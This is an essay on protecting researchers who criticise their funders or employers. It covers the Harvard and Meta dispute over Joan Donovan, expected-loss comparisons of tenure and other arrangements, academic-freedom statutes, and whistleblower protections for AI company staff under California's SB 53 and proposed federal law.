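Joan Donovan studied online disinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School, where she was research director of the Shorenstein Center. She had no tenure, and Harvard classed her as staff rather than faculty. In October 2021 she began planning a public archive of internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had collected to expose the harm the company did. That December, after Facebook had renamed itself Meta, a foundation run by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave Harvard $500 million.

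Donovan claims that Harvard dismantled her team to protect Meta's interests. In *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook* (Bajak, 2023), she says that her school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, stopped her from hiring, starting projects and raising money, and that the school then cut her contract short. She left in August 2023 and lost a project for which she said she had raised $12 million. She refused severance pay because she regarded it as payment for silence.

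In November 2023 her lawyers sent Harvard's president, the US Secretary of Education and others a complaint, Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023). Much of the case for donor influence is circumstantial. Columbia Journalism Review notes that Elmendorf was a friend of Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, and attended her wedding in 2022, four days before he moved to shut down the project.

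Harvard denied firing Donovan or letting Facebook influence its research. It said that the Kennedy School requires a faculty member to lead every research project, and that it had searched for one to take over hers, found nobody suitable, and given the project more than a year to wind down. Donovan said she knew of no such search. Harvard also said that the Zuckerberg gift had paid for an unrelated AI initiative and that none of it went to the Kennedy School.

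The Kennedy School also published an archive of the Facebook documents in 2023, although Donovan considered it less open and ambitious than the one she had planned. Meta asked for more than 800 redactions, and the school made about 160, nearly all to protect the names of junior employees and outsiders. A school determined to please Meta would probably not have released the documents, but Harvard could still have wanted to be rid of an outspoken critic.

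Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* reported that the Massachusetts attorney general's office said it was reviewing the complaint, while the US Department of Education would not say whether it was investigating. Neither appears to have published a finding. The Chronicle of Higher Education investigated Donovan's account in 2024. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Joan Donovan*, eleven former members of her project told the newspaper that they had seen no evidence of pressure from Meta. They might not have known about a private conversation between a dean and a donor, but nobody has produced evidence that one took place, and the public evidence does not prove Donovan's claim.

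Tenure would probably have helped Donovan whichever side is right. As a tenured professor, she could have led the project herself under the school's rule, and Harvard would have needed another reason to close it. A hostile dean could still have made it hard for her to hire people or hold conferences. Outside money could not keep the project going once the university withdrew its permission, as was also the case with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

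Donovan told GBH that she had been "duped" into believing being at Harvard would protect her. In The Washington Post's *Ousted propaganda scholar Joan Donovan accuses Harvard of bowing to Meta* (2023), Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that a university should extend academic freedom to anyone who does academic work, whatever their job title. Donovan's next job, at Boston University, was on the tenure track.

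### Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp feared the funders of AI safety research, not an AI company. In December 2021 they published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study threats to human survival, including advanced AI. They argued that a small group with unusual moral and technological beliefs had come to dominate the field, and that many more people should be involved in decisions about such threats. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar center in Cambridge. Neither had tenure, and both centers relied heavily on outside donors.

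In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors pay for much AI safety research. Some colleagues had urged Cremer and Kemp not to publish, and senior scholars had privately warned them that they and their institutions could lose funding if they criticized the movement's central figures. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the warnings were justified, and they did not report losing a grant because of the paper.

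Two important funders replied within days. Nick Beckstead of the FTX Foundation wrote that the paper would not count against Cremer and Kemp or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed and was glad they had published it. He added that whoever had warned them about funders had not been speaking for Open Philanthropy. Other readers thought the paper was weak or misrepresented its opponents, and some of the hostility Cremer and Kemp had met may have been honest disagreement about its quality.

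These replies are good evidence that two funders didn't want to punish criticism. But they came after publication, too late to reassure anyone who was already deciding whether to write something similar. Such promises are also hard to check. Grantmakers reject most applicants, often without a detailed explanation, and may not realize that irritation has affected their judgment. Beckstead's promise covered only his own decisions, and he resigned in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency company behind his foundation collapsed.

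A permanent salary would have made Cremer and Kemp less dependent on the next grant, but their institutions could still have lost income and they could still have lost friends. Even a tenured professor might hesitate to publish a paper if she thought twenty colleagues could lose their jobs because of it.

### Whether being in demand protects critics as well as tenure does

Researchers who can easily find another job may not need tenure. Most of the people in these cases found work. Gebru received job offers, and her former manager, Samy Bengio, quit Google and joined Apple. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Kokotajlo started a non-profit that forecasts AI progress.

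In the earlier worked example, an untenured researcher had a 5 percent chance of losing eight years' salary through dismissal. Suppose a sought-after researcher faces the same chance of dismissal but would find an equally good job within three months. If dismissed, she would lose only a quarter of a year's salary.

| Researcher | Loss from dismissal (years of salary) | Probability | Expected loss |
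|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | 8 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Sought-after company researcher | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The same researcher, who would also lose shares worth two years' salary | 2.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Specialist whose field has one funder | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

On these invented numbers, being in demand protects a researcher better than tenure does if she has no shares to lose. Her chance of dismissal would have to exceed 16 percent for her expected loss to be larger than the professor's. If she does have shares, her expected loss is nearly three times the professor's. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so the researchers who could most easily find another job may also have the most to lose by leaving.

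A new job also doesn't let a researcher continue the work that caused the trouble. Gebru and Mitchell could earn a living elsewhere, but they could no longer examine Google's systems from the inside or advise its engineers. A tenured professor who offends a company keeps her post and can publish another paper on the subject if she has the data. If companies dismiss critics who can easily find other jobs, they lose the people most likely to find problems, even though the critics themselves may be fine.

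Researchers who change employers may have to worry about a new funder. Gebru could not imagine returning to the industry soon, so in December 2021 she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) reports that it had raised $3.7 million, with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations. She wrote at the time that antagonizing a potential funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. The institute planned to earn some of its income from consulting to become more independent. Gebru still ran it in July 2026, when Scientific American asked her what American science should change (*Timnit Gebru*). She first answered that research money should not come from corporations or the military.

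#### The letter of July 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development, when it appeared in July 2026. The signatures might suggest that company researchers feel safe enough to speak. None of the signatories had tenure at those companies, but many had skills that other employers wanted.

But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and an employee doesn't need much protection to agree with her employer in public. Suppose the endorsement cut the chance of being dismissed for signing to one in 10,000. The expected loss would then be less than two hours' pay for the specialist in the table and a few minutes' pay for the sought-after researcher. Neither would have to worry about signing, so we can learn very little from the number of signatures about whether being in demand makes people braver. The letter would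 be a somewhat better test if employees had signed before they knew what their employers would do, or if many worked for companies that opposed it.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed a smaller letter calling for the freedom to warn the public about dangers and an end to agreements that forbade criticism. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, which had withdrawn its exit agreements weeks earlier. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. Demand for their skills was at its height, yet those still at the company thought it safer to hide their identities. Thirteen signers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they had more to fear than the people who signed the 2026 letter.

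### Who cannot easily find another job

Demand for leading AI researchers does little to protect people at the start of their careers. A junior researcher has few publications, so her next employer will rely heavily on her last supervisor's opinion of her. If she criticizes the organization that trained her, she may lose that reference. Many newcomers to AI safety hold fellowships that last only months, so an organization that dislikes their opinions can decline to keep them on when the fellowship ends.

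Visa holders may have excellent job prospects but too little time to use them. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. The sought-after researcher in the table needed three months to find work. A citizen would go without pay for those three months, but a visa holder might have to leave the country after two, perhaps with a partner and children who depend on her visa. She also needs an employer willing to handle the paperwork, which rules out some small non-profits.

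Specialists are in a weak position if only one organization funds their subject. In 2021 Simonite described AI ethics jobs outside the big companies as scarcer and much worse paid, especially for people without a doctorate in computer science. A researcher whose theoretical work on AI safety interests one foundation and no company would also struggle to find another employer for her skills, even if she is among the best in the world at it. She could retrain, but she would have to abandon the research she had hoped to protect.

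Even a sought-after company researcher's protection depends on what other employers will pay when she needs a job. Unlike tenure, which a professor keeps after a hiring boom ends, that protection could disappear in a downturn, when companies might also worry more about bad publicity.

### The critics nobody hears about

The known cases are a poor guide to how often critics suffer, because they leave out people who stayed silent. For example, two fields might each have 1,000 researchers who have found something their funder would dislike. Suppose 500 publish in the first field and only ten in the second, and five of them in each field lose their jobs. A newspaper reader would see the same number of dismissals in both fields, but a critic's chance of losing her job would be 1 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second.

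The public record also often omits critics who suffered no consequences, because a company tolerating criticism is rarely news. The record could therefore make retaliation against people who speak out look more common than it is, while understating how fear affects everyone else. A list of famous disputes isn't enough to tell which error is larger.

The cases probably also make it look easier for critics to find work than it is. Gebru was already well known for research on facial recognition when Google forced her out, and Donovan had testified before Congress. People with good job prospects risk less in a public fight. A postdoctoral researcher who loses her contract after a similar dispute may say nothing because she is looking for a job and doesn't want employers to consider her difficult.

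In remarks that MIT Sloan published after she left Google, Gebru suggested that someone who survives inside a technology company may not be "poking" at anything it cares about. If she is right, a company could have an excellent record of tolerating critics because researchers had learned to avoid the subjects that would test its tolerance. Reporters couldn't find the subjects they avoided by looking for dismissals, and the researchers' contracts might forbid them to explain.

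## Other ways to give researchers security

Most employers outside universities will never offer tenure, but they and their donors can protect researchers in other ways. The table compares eight arrangements by how much each reduces the risk of losing a job, a grant, or access to data and equipment. None protects a researcher's reputation much, although an employer or union can pay for lawyers and defend her in public.

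| Arrangement | Dismissal | Loss of grants | Loss of access | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed post | Protects only if the contract also limits dismissal | Protects if the endowment pays for research | Little help | Donor, in one large gift | University redirects the income, or donor influences who gets the post |
| Rolling multi-year contract | Delays it for years | No help | No help | Employer | Employer stops extending it |
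| Grant to a person instead of a project | No help | Protects until renewal | Little help | Grantmaker | Grantmaker declines to renew |
| Guaranteed bridge pay | Softens it | No help | No help | Employer or a shared fund | Employer runs out of money or demands silence in return |
| Several funders | No help | Protects well if they are independent | Helps if one can replace another's data | Researcher, in time spent applying | Funders share a donor or the same opinions |
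| Permanent government post | Usually protects | Protects if the laboratory has its own budget | Protects only for the government's own data | Taxpayers | Managers control publication, or the government changes the rules |
| Union contract | Protects through arbitration | No help | Sometimes helps | Employer and union members | Contract expires or leaves researchers out |
| Whistleblower law | Protects after certain reports | No help | No help | Employer, and the researcher who has to sue | Finding is not the kind of report the law covers |

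### Contracts, grants and unions

Under an ordinary five-year contract, a researcher has almost no security left in the final year, just when her employer is deciding whether to keep her. Under a rolling five-year contract, the employer adds another year every year. If the employer stops adding years, she still has four years of pay left, so she is never especially easy to threaten.

A simpler option is bridge pay, where the employer guarantees, say, two years' salary to anyone whose post it doesn't renew, whatever the reason. In the earlier worked example, an untenured researcher had a 5 percent chance of losing eight years' salary, an expected loss of 0.40 years' salary. Two years of bridge pay would reduce that to 0.30, and a rolling contract with four years left would reduce it to 0.20. Tenure reduced it to 0.04 because it makes dismissal much less likely, while bridge pay and rolling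 contracts only reduce how much salary a dismissed researcher loses.

Bridge pay is cheap if employers seldom use it. Suppose a non-profit has 50 researchers who each cost $250,000 a year, and it declines to renew the contracts of 5 percent of them each year. It would spend an average of $1.25 million a year on bridge pay, or 10 percent of its spending on those posts. But a non-profit is most likely to cut posts when it has no money, so someone else should hold the fund. The payment must also come without conditions. Otherwise, an employer could use it to buy a departing critic's silence, a risk that OpenAI's exit agreements also posed.

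A grant to a person rather than a project helps because the funder has no list of approved experiments from which to remove one it dislikes. HHMI's awards, which Azoulay and colleagues studied, work this way. Long, modest grants that could serve as insurance are rare. Myers and Tham examined 222,041 grants that American funders other than businesses made to large research institutions between 2000 and 2012, each lasting up to ten years and worth up to $2 million. Fewer than 1.5 percent both lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million.

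Having several funders can protect a researcher because an unwelcome finding may offend only one of them. The laboratory scientist in the worked example had a 20 percent chance of losing grants worth three years' salary, an expected loss of 0.60 years' salary. If four funders each paid a quarter and her finding offended only one, the expected loss would be 0.15 years' salary. If it offended all four, the expected loss would still be 0.60, but the chance of losing all the grants would fall from 20 percent to 0.16 percent if the funders decided independently. AI safety funders often share donors and advisers, so the real chance would be higher.

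Permanent government employees are usually hard to dismiss, but the Australian ecologists in government reported far more interference with their work than those in universities. A government can also weaken that protection. In February 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule allowing it to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees who influence policy into a category with few safeguards against dismissal.

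A union contract can be as strong as tenure if it provides for binding arbitration, which is how Sang Hea Kil got her job back at San José State. A contract can also create security where none existed. Lecturers at the University of California can earn appointments without an end date after six years because their union negotiated them. Margaret Mitchell's union at Google had no contract with the company and could only protest. Most professors at private American universities would struggle to get a union contract, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that faculty who help run their university can count as managers, who have no legal right to bargain collectively.

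### The price of an endowed post

A donor who endows a post gives a university a sum to invest, and the university spends a small percentage of it each year. The sum needed is

$$\text{endowment} = \frac{\text{annual cost}}{\text{payout rate}}$$

Endowing a post that costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits takes about $5.6 million if the university spends 4.5 percent of the endowment each year. A more cautious university that spent 4 percent would need $6.25 million, and one that spent 5 percent would need $5 million. Fifty posts at 4.5 percent would cost about $278 million, almost half of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

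That money would cover the researchers' pay but not the expenses of their research. Adding $150,000 a year for research would raise the cost of each post to about $8.9 million, and the cost of fifty posts to about $444 million.

The theorist needs only a secure salary, but for an experimental scientist, an endowment for research may be better value than one for salary. In the worked example, secure employment reduced the laboratory scientist's expected loss from 1.30 years' salary to 0.94, and most of the remaining loss came from the risk of losing grants. If another $3.3 million freed her from needing grants, her expected loss would fall to 0.34. The research endowment would therefore remove more of her risk than the salary endowment, and it would cost less. Many laboratories need far more than $150,000 a year, though, and a researcher who trains large AI models could spend that much in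 days.

For an endowment to give researchers security, the contract has to make them hard to dismiss and give them control of the income. Otherwise the university can redirect the money, as Sanjiv Kaul accuses his university of doing with funds that had supported his laboratory. Donors can also undermine that security, even if they cannot take the gift back. In 2018 George Mason University in Virginia acknowledged that some past agreements had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a say in selecting and evaluating professors. Donors with that power can keep critics from being appointed.

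Protecting one person may not require paying for a post forever. If the money earned 4.5 percent a year after inflation, about $4.1 million would pay the same $250,000 a year for thirty years, and about $2 million would pay it for ten.

### Academic freedom by statute

New Zealand and Britain protect academic freedom by law, without American-style tenure. New Zealand's law dates from 1990 and is now part of the Education and Training Act 2020. It gives academics the freedom, within the law, "to question and test received wisdom" and to state controversial or unpopular opinions. Under the law, universities are also expected to accept a role as "critic and conscience of society". Academics there also have ordinary employment rights, so a university needs a good reason and a fair process to dismiss them.

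In a prominent recent case, strangers threatened and harassed Siouxsie Wiles, a University of Auckland microbiologist who had become one of New Zealand's best-known commentators on Covid-19. She sued the university for failing to protect her. In 2024 the Employment Court ruled that the university had breached its duties as an employer, including its duty to protect her health and safety, and awarded her NZ$20,000. The court did not find that the university had violated her academic freedom. She won under employment law that also protects employees outside research. The case is weak evidence about funders, because she accused the university of doing too little about harassment by outsiders, not of punishing her for a finding.

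The New Zealand law also lets universities cut jobs for financial reasons. Several, including Victoria University of Wellington and Otago, made large cuts in 2023. A critic whose program closes would have to show that her opinions were the real reason.

Parliament deliberately created the same gap in British law. Many British academics once had tenure under their universities' own statutes. The Education Reform Act 1988 appointed commissioners to rewrite those statutes so that universities could make academics redundant. The change applied to anyone appointed or promoted after November 20, 1987, so a lecturer with the old protection lost it by accepting a promotion. In return, the commissioners had to protect academics' freedom to express controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their "jobs or privileges".

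A case at the University of Leicester shows how hard it is to tell redundancy from reprisal. In 2021 the university decided to stop supporting research in political economy and in critical management studies, a field often hostile to how companies are run, and made several business-school academics redundant. The university called this a change of strategy, while the academics' union called it an attack on academic freedom. Whichever description is right, the redundancies can worry other scholars in those fields.

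British law seems to have worked better for Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University who studied forced labor among China's Uyghurs. In early 2025 the university told her to stop that research. Chinese officials had pressured its staff in China, and China had blocked its websites, which made it harder to recruit students there. The university said it had also been unable to insure the work. After Murphy began legal action, it apologized in October 2025 and let her resume. Her findings had threatened a source of her employer's income, so this is one of the closest real cases to the injury count. She kept her job but lost months of research.

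A 2017 survey suggests that many British academics don't feel protected. Terence Karran and Lucy Mallinson found that about 35 percent of the union members they questioned had censored themselves, compared with about 19 percent of academics elsewhere in the European Union. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and countries differ in many ways besides their laws, so the survey doesn't show that the loss of tenure caused the gap. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, whose main duties took effect in August 2025, has since strengthened protection for academics in England, and it also protects their chances of promotion.

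### Whistleblower rules for AI workers

These statutes apply to universities. A researcher at an AI company has to rely on whistleblower law, which forbids employers to punish people for certain reports. Most such laws protect reports of illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the AI company employees who called for a right to warn in 2024 objected that the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

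California went further with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The act covers companies that use extremely large amounts of computing power to build AI models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees of these companies who report a breach of it, such as a misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risks. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. It is unclear how broad this group is. It might include someone who protects a model from theft, or only a few members of a safety team.

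The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the model must be at risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers only certain dangers:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
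- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

According to LawAI, a report that a model had caused hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify for protection, and a report of a cyberattack directed by a person would not, however large the attack. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law can protect a report of significant danger to one person.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, or outside firms that evaluate models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, which is about ten minutes of revenue for the smallest company that the law classes as large. Employees have stronger remedies of their own, because they can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that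 it would have dismissed her anyway.

Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A rule requiring OpenAI to prove its explanation would have helped her. But concerns about child safety would not usually meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed to report a breach of some law to be protected.

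Large companies must also let the employees who handle critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who reported every month and the board every quarter. Such reports could resolve a concern without anyone risking her job. However, one flaw LawAI found is that an employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. If someone reveals her identity and her evidence is weak, she may have no claim.

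#### Europe and Congress

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation, which LawAI considers important around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can protect someone who goes to the press, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act in time on her report or the public is in imminent danger. The directive only protects people who reveal breaches of the law, so it does not help a researcher who finds that a lawful product works badly.

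The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026 and that it was still pending on November 5. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

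The federal bill has no threshold of 50 deaths, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not protect evaluators hired to test AI models or employees who report violations of state AI laws. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 might therefore have to rely on California's protection alone.

Congress could also override state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would replace only state laws weaker than its own rules. That approach would be more likely to leave SB 53's protections in place.

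#### Reporting is not publishing

According to the text on FindLaw, SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't list scientific journals. A company can't use a contract to prevent a protected report, but it can still require researchers to get its approval before they publish.

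Many unwelcome findings would not qualify as reports anyway. Timnit Gebru's paper on language models, for example, did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or describe a particular disaster. A study that found a company's preferred safety method less effective than a rival's would be just as hard to report, but it might matter more to safety in the long run than a report of one breach.

Reporting and publishing also serve different people. An official who receives a report can investigate and may keep it confidential. Other scientists need to see a finding, with its methods and data, to check it and build on it. A researcher who can tell the attorney general about a danger but can't tell her colleagues has legal protection without academic freedom. Whistleblower law is still valuable to her because it covers some of the most serious things she might learn, but it doesn't replace a secure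 job and the right to publish.

### Whether AI safety should have more long posts

Some AI safety researchers already have long-term support, mostly through universities. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a tenured professor at Berkeley. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program gives university researchers renewable five-year funding, and some of them work on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from powerful technologies, has offered doctoral fellowships that last up to five years. Five years is long by the field's standards, but many tenure-track probations last at least as long.

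One objection to offering more long-term posts is that funders will choose some of the wrong people. AI safety has few researchers with long records, so mistakes are likely. Suppose 30 percent of appointments turn out badly. A funder that made 50 permanent appointments would keep 15 disappointing researchers for decades. If it instead reviewed everyone after five years, correctly identified those 15 and replaced them with people just as likely to disappoint, it would have only four or five.

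Reviewers would miss some mistakes, and the review could become a pretext for removing critics. Funders can limit that danger by choosing scientists with no stake in the funder as reviewers. They can also require evidence of poor work over several years, so that nobody loses a job soon after an embarrassing paper.

Another objection is that the field's priorities change quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, spent years on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. In 2024 it stopped supporting the team working on that theory and concentrated on persuading policymakers and the public. If those researchers had held posts for life, the institute would have had less money for its new plan.

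But a secure post need not tie a researcher to one subject. About two-thirds of the newly tenured professors whom Tripodi and colleagues studied took up a new topic within five years. Donors may also be wrong that priorities have changed. If the main donors in a field drop a subject, the researchers who work on it are best placed to argue that this is a mistake, but they are about to lose their salaries. I think this is the strongest reason to give some researchers security in a field with a few dominant donors.

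Long posts also mean funding fewer people. The $278 million that would endow 50 posts forever could pay about 140 researchers for ten years, if the money earned 4.5 percent a year after inflation. This objection is especially strong for funders who expect the most important decisions about AI within a decade, because an endowment would hold back most of their money until it might do little good.

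However, not everyone needs a long-term post. Fifty secure researchers would be about 8 percent of the 620 people in the 2025 tally of technical staff. Colleagues on short contracts could bring them awkward findings, as some of the Australian ecologists did. This would help only if the secure researchers had their own data and computing power and were willing to use their freedom on others' behalf.

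A single, nonrenewable ten-year term would answer several of these objections. The United States uses a similar arrangement for the Comptroller General, who audits the federal government and serves one fifteen-year term. Nobody can punish the holder by refusing a renewal, and a bad appointment eventually ends. Fifty ten-year posts would cost about $99 million, or $158 million with $150,000 a year each for research. Researchers could also speak freely from their first day, rather than after seven years on a tenure track. Near the end of the term, however, they will need another job and may become wary of offending potential employers.
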